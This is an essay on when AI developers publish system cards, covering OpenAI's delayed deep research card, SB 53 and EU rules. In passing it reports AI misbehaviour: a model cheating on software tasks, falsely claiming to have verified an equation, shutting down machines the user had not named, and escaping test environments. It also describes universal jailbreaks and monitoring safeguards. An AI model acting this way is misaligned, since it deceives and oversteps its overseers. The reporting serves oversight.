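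OpenAI had already tested o3-mini with browsing. In one red-teaming exercise, the models could search the web and run code, and 19.5% of testers' attempts involved browsing. OpenAI also gave o3-mini a browser for simulated laboratory tasks such as ordering DNA. But these tests did not cover deep research, which was specially trained to plan long searches and combine what it found.

Until OpenAI published the late card, customers also could not have known that deep research used a second model, a version of o3-mini, to summarise its reasoning for them. OpenAI disclosed in the card that it had tested this summariser on prohibited content. In a direct comparison it reported there, with browsing available to all the models, red teamers looking for risky advice judged o3-mini slightly safer than deep research, preferring it in about 55% of cases.

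Publishing the deep research card earlier would not have improved the o3-mini tests, however, because OpenAI had both models in-house and could have tested them together without publishing anything. If it didn't, the fault lay in how its teams coordinated.

The date mattered to people outside the company who relied on OpenAI's published results to judge how fast AI was advancing. For most of February, the latest hacking scores they had from OpenAI were o3-mini's. Customers were already using a much stronger model:

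| Hacking challenges solved within 12 tries | o3-mini, published 31 January | Deep research without browsing, published 25 February |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 61% | 82% |
| College | 21% | 55% |
| Professional | 21% | 47% |

Anyone who relied on the o3-mini card would have underestimated the performance of OpenAI's best available model on the professional challenges by more than half. OpenAI's outlook on biology also changed between the two cards. In January OpenAI wrote that its models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because they could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. In February it warned that they were close to giving novices meaningful help. The two statements are compatible, but a biosecurity planner would treat them very differently.

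More recently, Mahajan and his co-author could not check the accidental test of GPT-5.2 Pro against any official results. They guessed that the model had been the best available for biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses for about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. They wrote that better information might have changed their estimate of when AI would become seriously dangerous. They proposed that an existing organisation set up a team of one to three people to test such models soon after release.

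Independent researchers such as Mahajan need published figures. A company could share sensitive results in confidence with governments and selected evaluators, which would serve some of this work without helping competitors or attackers, but it would leave those researchers out. The cybersecurity scores and ratings in the deep research card were evidently safe to publish, since OpenAI did publish them.

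### Three different deadlines

The critics of the deep research launch mostly wanted a card on the day of first outside access, which was 2 February. Brundage and Mowshowitz both complained as soon as the tool was out that it had no card, and Mowshowitz rejected the idea that a launch to Pro subscribers alone was too limited to count. Saahil Gupta's later petition asked OpenAI to publish the card immediately instead of at the Plus release.

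A card published on launch day gives customers something to consult, but nobody has time to study a long technical document before use begins. The argument for checking the reasoning before people are exposed therefore supports an earlier date. Suppose outside readers need five days to spot a serious fault in a card and OpenAI needs two more to fix it. If nobody finds the fault any other way, a card published 23 days after launch leaves customers exposed for 30 days. Publishing the card on launch day reduces that to seven days, and publishing it a week before launch reduces it to zero.

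Fewer critics make the second version of the demand, that outsiders get time to read the card before release. Neither Brundage nor Mowshowitz asked for a reading period in their comments on deep research, and Adler's minimum testing period is for developers to run tests, not for outsiders to read the results. A fixed reading period would also delay useful products, and would achieve little if no reader could persuade the company to change anything. Still, Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed results for its Mythos model, including a large advance in hacking ability, before releasing it.

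The third version would move disclosure earlier, to when a company starts using a model widely internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that developers prepare model or system cards before internal deployment and share them, at minimum, with staff who may use the system and with selected government bodies. These cards would not have to be public.

Critics want the card earlier because a model can do damage without reaching a customer. Someone could steal it, or it could weaken the safety research and code it works on. In 2026, OpenAI had to pause internal access to its long-running model, and a card timed to a later product launch would have come after the incidents that led to the pause.

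Charnock and colleagues also want disclosure about internal use, but they doubt that cards tied to product releases are the best way to get it. A company changes its internal models constantly, and some of its uses for them are unrelated to any product. They propose a separate report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. Their priorities for disclosure include how far internal models are ahead of public ones and how much of the work on training new models is reviewed by human experts. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would see the sensitive parts. The researchers concede that frequent triggers could lead companies to rush their reports, and that outsiders would struggle to verify them.

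Charnock and colleagues are concerned with models that do "privileged" work, such as AI research, safety testing or generating training data, so not every internal use would trigger a report. When deep research launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that it had been eye-opening how many people at the company used the tool for online shopping. Employees were using it widely before the public had access, but shopping alone would not have counted.

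Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questions the launch-day deadline itself. In August 2025, he argued in *Attaching requirements to model releases has…* that most of the risk probably comes from internal deployment, and that tying disclosure to releases encourages people to think a model is safe until it goes on sale. He preferred quarterly disclosure or a deadline after release, such as a month later. He did not want to require disclosure before internal use either, because companies would resist and the rush would get worse.

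OpenAI's deep research card would have met a one-month deadline with a week to spare. GPT-4o's card, published after an 87-day wait, would have missed it by almost two months but could still have fit a quarterly schedule.

Greenblatt's proposal depends on treating the results for one model as evidence about the next. He considers this acceptable while progress is gradual and developers keep their safeguards well ahead of their models' abilities, ideally by six months. If AI research sped up greatly, he would want more frequent reports. Deep research only partly met these conditions, because its hacking ability was well above anything in OpenAI's earlier cards but stayed below the High level.

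## Did publishing late break a promise or a law?

OpenAI did not miss a deadline when it published the deep research system card 23 days after launch. It had promised to report on the safety of its models, but no promise before the launch set a date, and no law in force at the time required a public report by launch day. The delay did conflict with the purpose of a commitment OpenAI had made to the White House. California has since introduced a deadline that would probably apply to a similar launch today.

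### Promises in force in February 2025

In July 2023 OpenAI and other AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The sixth, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the safety evaluations, any weaknesses that affect how people should use the model, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A system card fits this description closely, and in its update of 7 February 2025 OpenAI listed its cards as progress on the commitments.

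The commitment has no deadline, so the main question is whether it covered deep research. It applies only to models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it defines that frontier with examples such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. "Current" could mean July 2023 or the day of a release. Deep research would probably qualify either way, because it ran on an early version of o3, which was stronger than any model OpenAI had released.

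The commitments do not define "public release", so it is harder to settle whether the Pro launch was one. A subscription that anyone can buy is closer to a public release than to a private trial, although OpenAI distinguished between Pro subscribers and everyone else. The companies' stated reason for the commitment was that people should know what the AI systems they use can and cannot do. That reason also supports including Pro subscribers, who were using deep research from the first day.

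A strict reader could take one sentence in the introduction to the commitments to mean that test results must come out before the product does. The sentence describes a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", which includes testing them and publishing the results. But it is part of a statement of principles, and the numbered commitment on reports does not repeat the word "before".

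OpenAI and fifteen other organisations made further promises at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to provide "public transparency" about how they did so, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. The commitments set no deadline for this disclosure. The only deadline was for each organisation to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. OpenAI had already published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023.

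That framework set strict conditions for releasing a model but contained little about publication. OpenAI (2023) promised to make its reports and decisions visible to the board and within the company, and mentioned system cards only as an example of its existing safety work. Its one promise about publication was to update a public Scorecard of risk ratings frequently, and it did not tie those updates to launches. OpenAI first published deep research's rating in each category in the system card, 23 days after launch. An update after 23 days can still count as frequent, but the 87-day delay for GPT-4o is harder to defend.

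In *We're in Deep Research*, Mowshowitz called the launch "strongly against the spirit" of the White House and Seoul commitments. He attributed the phrase "all new significant model public releases" to both, but it comes only from the White House text. The Seoul signatories agreed more generally to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

His judgement is fair for the White House commitment, whose stated purpose was to inform users. He was also right to use the word "spirit", because OpenAI did publish a report with the required kinds of content. A promise without a date presumably means publication within a reasonable time, and 23 days is not obviously unreasonable. By the same standard, GPT-4o was more serious. OpenAI released it to free users and developers at once, so its release was public even under the distinction OpenAI later drew for deep research.

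OpenAI gave no date for the deep research system card until after the launch, when it tied the card to the Plus release. It kept that promise. All these commitments were voluntary, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

### OpenAI's revised policy of April 2025

Seven weeks after the deep research card, OpenAI added a disclosure clause to the Preparedness Framework. For "major deployments", it promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked risk and its reasons for deploying. If a model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI will also describe its safeguards. The company may redact or summarise this information to protect intellectual property or safety.

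The clause is a clearer promise to publish than the one in the 2023 framework, but it still has no deadline and doesn't define "major deployments". The rules on which systems OpenAI must test are broader and more specific. They include every frontier model it plans to deploy externally and any agent that substantially advances the state of the art. Deep research would have met both descriptions, so OpenAI would have had to test it. The company could still have argued that a launch to Pro subscribers was not major enough to require publication.

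OpenAI's employees, unlike its customers, may ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information.

OpenAI was more definite in the accompanying announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, where it promised to continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". It listed six examples, including GPT-4o and deep research. Both of those cards came out after outsiders first had access, so "with" cannot mean on the day of first access. The statement is true of deep research if the release was the one to Plus subscribers on 25 February. No similar reading works for the text version of GPT-4o, which free users had from May.

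### California's deadline

California turned part of this voluntary practice into law with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. He had vetoed a similar bill by the same state senator the year before (MultiState, 2025). SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and does not apply to either of OpenAI's late cards, which came out long before then.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card with the required contents counts as this report.

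Every developer of a frontier model must state basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took under its own safety framework. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

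A report limited to the legal minimum could leave out parts of what the deep research card covered, such as how often malicious web pages fooled the tool, how well it protected personal data and how often it invented facts. A developer could meet the legal deadline by publishing its summary of catastrophic risks on launch day, then publish its product test results weeks later.

SB 53 is much clearer than the earlier promises about which customers count. It defines deploying a model as to "make a frontier model available to a third party for use", or for modification, copying or combination with other software. The only exception is access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model. This exception covers red teamers, but the law has none for expensive subscriptions, small groups of customers or products that the developer calls previews.

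A large developer that fails to publish a compliant report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. OpenAI would take in $1 million in a month from 5,000 Pro subscribers paying $200 each. The fine alone would be a weak deterrent for a company of its size, although a public finding that it had broken a safety law could hurt it more by damaging its reputation.

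### If deep research launched to Pro subscribers today

Suppose OpenAI launched deep research now, with the model, customers and documents of February 2025. Whether it owed the public a report on the first day would depend on five questions:

| Question under SB 53 | The facts for deep research | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is OpenAI a large frontier developer? | OpenAI accepts that the law applies to it | Yes |
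| Did it make the model available to a third party for use? | Pro subscribers could use the tool from the first day | Yes |
| Was the primary purpose to develop or evaluate the model? | OpenAI watched how customers used the tool, but it sold them a finished product | Almost certainly not |
| Was the model new or substantially modified? | OpenAI had not released o3 before | Yes |
| Did training take more than 10²⁶ computing operations? | OpenAI has not published the figure | Unknown |

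The case depends on whether the model counts as a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. If the original run took 7 × 10²⁵ operations and later training took another 4 × 10²⁵, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law would cover the model, even though neither stage reaches the threshold alone. For deep research, the total would include the training that turned a base model into o3 and the training that then taught it to browse.

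Outsiders cannot do this calculation for o3 because OpenAI does not disclose how much computing power it used to train the model. The company also discloses little about other aspects of training. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of AI developers' transparency, gave it a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquired the data for o3 and o4-mini. The Attorney General could ask for the computing figure in an investigation, but a customer who suspected that a report was missing could not establish that the law required one.

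SB 53 would have required a report only if the model was above the threshold. In that case, the report would have been due by 2 February, even if OpenAI called the launch limited. The free version of deep research could have been exempt even if the Pro version was not, because the free version ran on the smaller o4-mini.

The law would not have forced OpenAI to publish the whole card on the first day either. It requires summaries, and OpenAI published a very short one on 3 February, in a note reporting that it had tested the model and rated it Medium. That note was a day late and did not mention outside evaluators. A few more paragraphs in the launch post might have been enough to comply, without the tables that later showed how the model had performed.

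The example would be less clear if OpenAI had already released o3 with its own card. The answer would then depend on whether training the model to browse made it a "substantially modified version". SB 53 leaves much of that judgment to the developer, which must explain in its safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report.

### The European Union and New York

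The European Union also has a launch-day deadline, but for a report to a regulator. The EU's AI Act includes obligations for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply through a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Developers who sign it must give the EU's AI Office a detailed Model Report "by the time they place a model on the market".

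A developer can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The developer must still send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape.

If the code had applied, OpenAI's timetable for deep research would have fitted within these limits. OpenAI opened the tool to Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area on 5 February 2025 and published the card on 25 February, fourteen business days later. It could have submitted the full report that day, provided it had sent the interim one on 5 February. The 87-day wait for GPT-4o would have been far too long.

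A developer could meet this deadline without telling customers anything. Developers must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and the code sets no date for publishing it. The public in California gets a report by launch day, though it may be brief, whereas the EU's fuller report goes to the regulator at about the same time and the public may have to wait.

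The European code is more specific about changes to an existing model. One of its examples of a reason to update a report is giving a model access to more tools, which would describe adding a browser to o3. Another is letting a model use more computing power when it answers, which describes the Pro versions for which OpenAI has published no separate card. An update is necessary only if the change materially undermines the original case for accepting the risks. If it does and the change was deliberate, the developer must complete the update before customers in the EU get the new version.

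The EU obligations began on 2 August 2025, six months after deep research launched. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers were to begin on 2 August 2026.

In 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which is similar to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to the California law. It was due to take effect in January 2027, so it did not apply to OpenAI's late cards either.

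Federal law could still override these state rules, and under its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order does not itself cancel a state law. Nine months later, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) still described SB 53 as in effect. By then, Sam Altman was calling for federal regulation.

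### OpenAI's legal framework and the complaints against it

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a separate document for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations in California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy and can apply to models below the legal computing thresholds.

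In the section on model reporting, OpenAI says it records the results of its risk assessments in a report that serves as its transparency report in California and its Model Report in the EU. It also says it publishes details "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches". This is closer to a launch-day promise than anything in the Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI does not define a launch or commit to a full card. Since California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, a late card could now create legal problems both by missing a statutory deadline and by departing from OpenAI's stated practice.

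For models covered by EU law, OpenAI also promises to decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will not consider an update necessary if a model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one OpenAI has already assessed.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Both times, OpenAI had published its safety results at launch, and the dispute was about what it had done or left out, not about a late system card.

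The first complaint, in February 2026, was about safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as High risk for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project argued this rating required extra protection against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have added that protection before the release.

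OpenAI replied that its framework required the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It said its tests and experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

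The wording mostly supports Calvin's argument. In the Preparedness Framework's table of risks, OpenAI lists protection against a misaligned model among the safeguards for High cybersecurity risk, without making it depend on autonomy. Long-range autonomy appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the possible harm. But the safeguard is for "large-scale internal deployment", so a critic would also need to show that OpenAI was using the model widely inside the company.

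The second complaint, in September 2026, was about missing risk tiers. The Frontier Governance Framework describes three tiers, with Tier 3 the most dangerous, and four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini reported that OpenAI had not assigned tiers in the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 release or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year.

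OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. Its system cards rated the models under the Preparedness Framework.

That answer works better for cyberattacks than for loss of control. OpenAI defines Tier 3 for cyberattacks in almost the same words as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, so a reader who knew that GPT-6 Astra was Critical could infer its tier. The framework has no overall rating for the risk that a model will escape human control, though it does track one possible cause, a model's ability to improve itself. This gap was notable in 2026, after OpenAI's own models had broken out of a test environment.

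OpenAI has some defence in its own wording. It commits to using risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it has not yet defined any for harmful manipulation. But SB 53 requires developers to summarise the results of assessments they carry out under their frameworks. If OpenAI assessed loss of control before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it should have summarised the result. If it did no assessment, it would have to explain why one was not appropriate or practicable for its most capable model.

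No authority is publicly known to have penalised or sued OpenAI over either complaint, or over the late cards for GPT-4o and deep research. When Nolan asked about the February complaint, the California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

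## Can a card come first without being rushed or thinned?

OpenAI's releases in 2026 suggest that a card can come first without being rushed or thinned. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, it published a detailed card the same day, then a fuller one when it opened the models to everyone. It published the card for GPT-6 Astra at launch and publicly corrected it over the following weeks. But a card published on time can still be poor. Many of the results in the card OpenAI released with o1 in December 2024 came from an earlier version of the model.

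### The GPT-5.6 preview

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI published the first of its two cards, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), on 26 June 2026, as the partners got access.

The US government had asked for the preview. According to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026), Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" and that he hoped for a wider rollout a couple of weeks later. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that officials feared foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit the software flaws such models find. OpenAI agreed but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and developers.

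The wait before the general release on 9 July is a drawback, but the card did not cause it. OpenAI had the card ready on the first day of the preview, then waited for the White House, which cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with the company.

The partners were a far more limited group than the Pro subscribers who first got deep research, since OpenAI had selected them and told the government who they were. If a narrow first stage justified postponing a card, OpenAI could have given that reason here.

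The preview card was substantial, with OpenAI's risk ratings and summaries of tests by four outside organisations. OpenAI rated all three models High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, concluded that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. Irregular, a security company, tested Sol on 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and hardware, and Sol solved 19 of them. Apollo Research found no evidence that the risk of catastrophic scheming was substantially higher than in earlier models.

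Outside assessors evidently can finish in time for a first release. METR's report on Sol has the same date as the preview card, whereas its assessment of GPT-4o came only after the text launch. METR caught Sol cheating unusually often on software tasks, so it did not treat its usual measure of the model's ability as reliable. It still judged from other evidence that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

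OpenAI also included unflattering findings. During internal use, Sol could not find the three virtual machines it was supposed to delete, and shut down work on three others that the user had not named. In another case, Sol wrote in a research draft that it had verified an equation when it had not.

An early card can also contain forecasts that people can later test. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. Outsiders could check that forecast if OpenAI published the real rate. OpenAI did not publish real rates for the forecasts in its GPT-5.5 card, explaining that it had changed its method too much for a fair comparison.

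### What changed in 13 days

OpenAI had said in the preview card that it would publish an updated version at the general release. Most of the text and test results are the same in that version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The main differences concern how well the safeguards work:

| Subject | Preview card, 26 June | Full card, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratings | High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, below High in self-improvement | The same |
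| OpenAI's decision on the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview period | Sufficient for general availability |
| Outside tests of the model | SecureBio, Irregular, METR and Apollo Research | The same four, and the UK AI Security Institute |
| Outside attempts to break the safeguards | Mentioned, without separate results | Accounts of work by four private groups and the UK institute |
| Dangerous cyber cases that OpenAI's monitoring caught in a test | 81.6% | 80.6% |
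| The same, looking only at the user's prompt | 71.6% | 74.9% |

The most important addition concerns universal jailbreaks, each a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different forbidden requests. In June, OpenAI reported that its automated search for them had used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The best attack it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and on none after fixes.

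The full card includes the same result, but also a much less comforting one from the UK institute. In every round of testing, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some allowed long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing ways to exploit them. The testers had advantages that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of the policy and immediate feedback from the filters. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

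Someone who read only the preview card would therefore have had too favourable a picture of the safeguards. It is not clear how much of the new information OpenAI already had in June. The four private groups began testing on 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview card, and continued for over a month. OpenAI did not say when the institute's rounds of testing took place.

In a hacking test the institute also ran, Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small business networks with weak security, if someone directed it to and it already had access to the network.

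OpenAI narrowed one of its claims in the full card. In June it justified broad access by arguing that its models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. In the July version of that passage, it compared finding and fixing flaws with "reliably carrying out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". The new wording fits the institute's result better, because a weakly defended business network is not a hardened target. But OpenAI left the broader claim in the introduction, which more people are likely to read.

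The later card still had errors despite the extra time. Both versions contain a garbled sentence about the biology tests, and both have a reference in the bias results that points to a chart about factual errors. OpenAI also did not list its changes, so readers of the preview card had to compare it with an 80-page document to find the new results.

The 13 days did improve the evidence on safeguards, which mattered most for opening the models to everyone. They also gave future customers nearly two weeks to read most of the card before they had access, which few critics of deep research had asked for. But OpenAI published the institute's new jailbreak findings on the day of the general release, so the public had no time to discuss them first.

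### GPT-6 Astra and its change log

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead warned the public early, announced the risk rating shortly before release and published the card at launch.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, disclosed that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, though it had not yet given the model that rating. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules.

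OpenAI then announced the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported it before the release. The announcement included the main evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

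OpenAI released Astra and its card two days later. The public thus had 27 days' notice that the model might be Critical, and two days' notice of the rating and the main reasons for it. Before deep research was released, outsiders had neither kind of notice. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections, not to finish the card.

The first corrections came on 9 September, six days after launch. The most important concerned a test inspired by the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI wrote in the change log that it had clarified how this test related to Astra's training and which of its alignment tests it had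 built after training. It also added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

The change mattered because readers needed to know how the test related to training before deciding how much a score of zero meant. A model may do well on a test because it has practised on something similar. Readers had the result for six days without that explanation. The short summary that OpenAI published separately on launch day still gives the favourable alignment results without the caveat now in the card's overview.

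On 9 September OpenAI also revised its account of how often the model reasons about being graded, removing one chart to reduce confusion and adding examples. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health test, which it had run with the wrong settings. The incorrect scores had been public for 19 days. The log records the error but not the old scores, so a reader cannot tell from it how large the correction was.

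Publishing on the first day risks mistakes like these, although waiting would not necessarily have prevented them. OpenAI might have found the faulty health scores only because people were reading the card, or it might have found them anyway. Readers can at least use the log to date the corrections. OpenAI provided no such log when it replaced the table of risks in the deep research card.

### Google, xAI and Anthropic

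Two of the other developers that have faced this choice published late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. It said that experimental releases were a limited way to collect feedback, and that it intended to publish a card when the model became generally available. But within days of the launch, Google had opened the model to free users of its Gemini app.

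Google's reasoning was close to OpenAI's in February, except that Google called its release "experimental" rather than "limited". The "experimental" label was a weaker reason for delay than a Pro-only launch, because a free product can reach far more people than one that costs $200 a month. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google in an open letter of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul summit. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

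xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August, six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said soon after the launch that it had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but xAI had not published the results. It is not known to have given a reason for the wait.

By contrast, Anthropic published a detailed system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that it shared only with selected organisations in April 2026. The card was useful to people other than customers, such as security staff who needed to know what attackers might soon be able to do.

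Publishing a card did not settle whether access to the model was safe. SiliconANGLE reported that the Trump administration, citing national security, forced Anthropic to take Mythos and a companion model offline in June. Holmberg wrote in early July that the government had only just eased the restrictions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview went to a similarly select group, so by then both companies had published full-length cards for models that most people could not yet use.

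### The o1 card and the pressure of frequent launches

OpenAI's o1 is the best evidence against insisting on a launch-day card. Its system card (OpenAI, 2024) is dated 5 December 2024, the day the company released the model. Readers soon noticed that o1 scored worse on some tests than o1-preview, the version it replaced.

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier version, which was worse at following instructions. Asked why OpenAI had not repeated the tests and revised the card, Roon said that progress was so fast that "we must write more of these model cards". He also said that the severe-risk tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show off its abilities.

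Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this made the mismatch worse. If the released model is more capable than the tested one, the results understate its risks. He suspected o1 might deserve a Medium rating in categories where OpenAI had rated it Low. He also wanted to know which results applied to o1 pro, the more powerful version for Pro subscribers. He sent OpenAI his questions on 11 December and had received no substantive answer two days later.

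OpenAI addressed the mismatch in some versions of the card. A copy of one passage, *Scope of testing*, lists a nearly final version of o1 and the version released on 5 December. According to the passage, the released version was slightly better at following instructions and formatting, and the earlier severe-risk results still applied. Mowshowitz complained that the card gave no warning that it was out of date, which suggests OpenAI added or expanded this passage after publication.

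OpenAI should label each result with the version it tested, but the mismatch between versions is a weak reason to publish later. Eight weeks after o1, OpenAI published the o3-mini card on launch day with a list of which tests it had run on which version. A few sentences were enough to prevent most of the confusion. If the difference between versions might change a rating, OpenAI would have to repeat the tests, but it would need those results to decide on the release anyway.

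Roon's remark points to the more lasting problem of frequent launches leaving less time for each card. According to The News International, David Robinson made a similar complaint when he resigned, writing that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. Between March and September 2026, OpenAI published cards for major models every seven to ten weeks.

The cards have not become shorter. The full GPT-5.6 card has about 20 more pages than the GPT-4 card of 2023, and far more outside testing. But OpenAI saves work in ways that leave less evidence for some models:

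- It tested only Sol on the three biology tasks meant to detect Critical ability, although the card covers Terra and Luna too.
- It ruled out Critical hacking ability in the two smaller models by pointing to Sol's results and their lower scores on simpler tests.
- It ran 34 of the 40 challenges in one hacking benchmark because of technical problems.
- It referred readers to older cards for much of its account of how attackers might misuse the models.

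Most of these shortcuts are reasonable. If Sol cannot do something, a weaker model in the same family probably cannot either. But the shortcuts mean that a long card can contain less new evidence about a particular model than its length suggests.

Some omissions have nothing to do with time. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* noted that OpenAI described the models' safeguards in detail but, as usual, revealed little about how it built the models. OpenAI also left parts of its internal report on safeguards out of the card because they might help attackers. It would presumably have withheld both from a later card too.

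### A card in two stages

The GPT-5.6 approach comes closest to satisfying both sides, provided OpenAI adds a change log like Astra's. OpenAI publishes the first version of the card when anyone outside the company and its testers gets access, and that version supports only the decision to grant that access. An updated version supports the wider release, with dated notes showing what changed between the two.

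Most customers would still get a finished document that included the later tests, and the first customers would get the information critics wanted them to have. In the case of deep research, dated notes would also have shown whether the weeks of extra testing found anything.

OpenAI should improve on the GPT-5.6 timetable by publishing the update a few days before the wider release, at least when it contains a serious new finding such as the institute's jailbreaks. Otherwise, most customers get access before outsiders have had time to question the evidence that justified it. Two days' notice, as with Astra's rating, is enough for journalists and specialists to raise obvious objections but probably too short for a full review of an 80-page card.

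Writing two versions takes more work than writing one, though OpenAI reused most of the GPT-5.6 preview card in July. The company also has to correct its mistakes in public, and competitors see its test results earlier. For a small change to an existing product, a short addendum like the one for Codex would be enough.

The biggest drawback is a possible delay to the first stage. OpenAI has not disclosed how long it takes to turn finished test results into a card. If it takes a week and staff start only when testing ends, the first customers wait a week longer. Staff can avoid much of that wait by writing during testing, but late results may then force them to revise the draft or postpone the launch. Pro subscribers used deep research for 23 days without a card, more than three times as long as a one-week delay.
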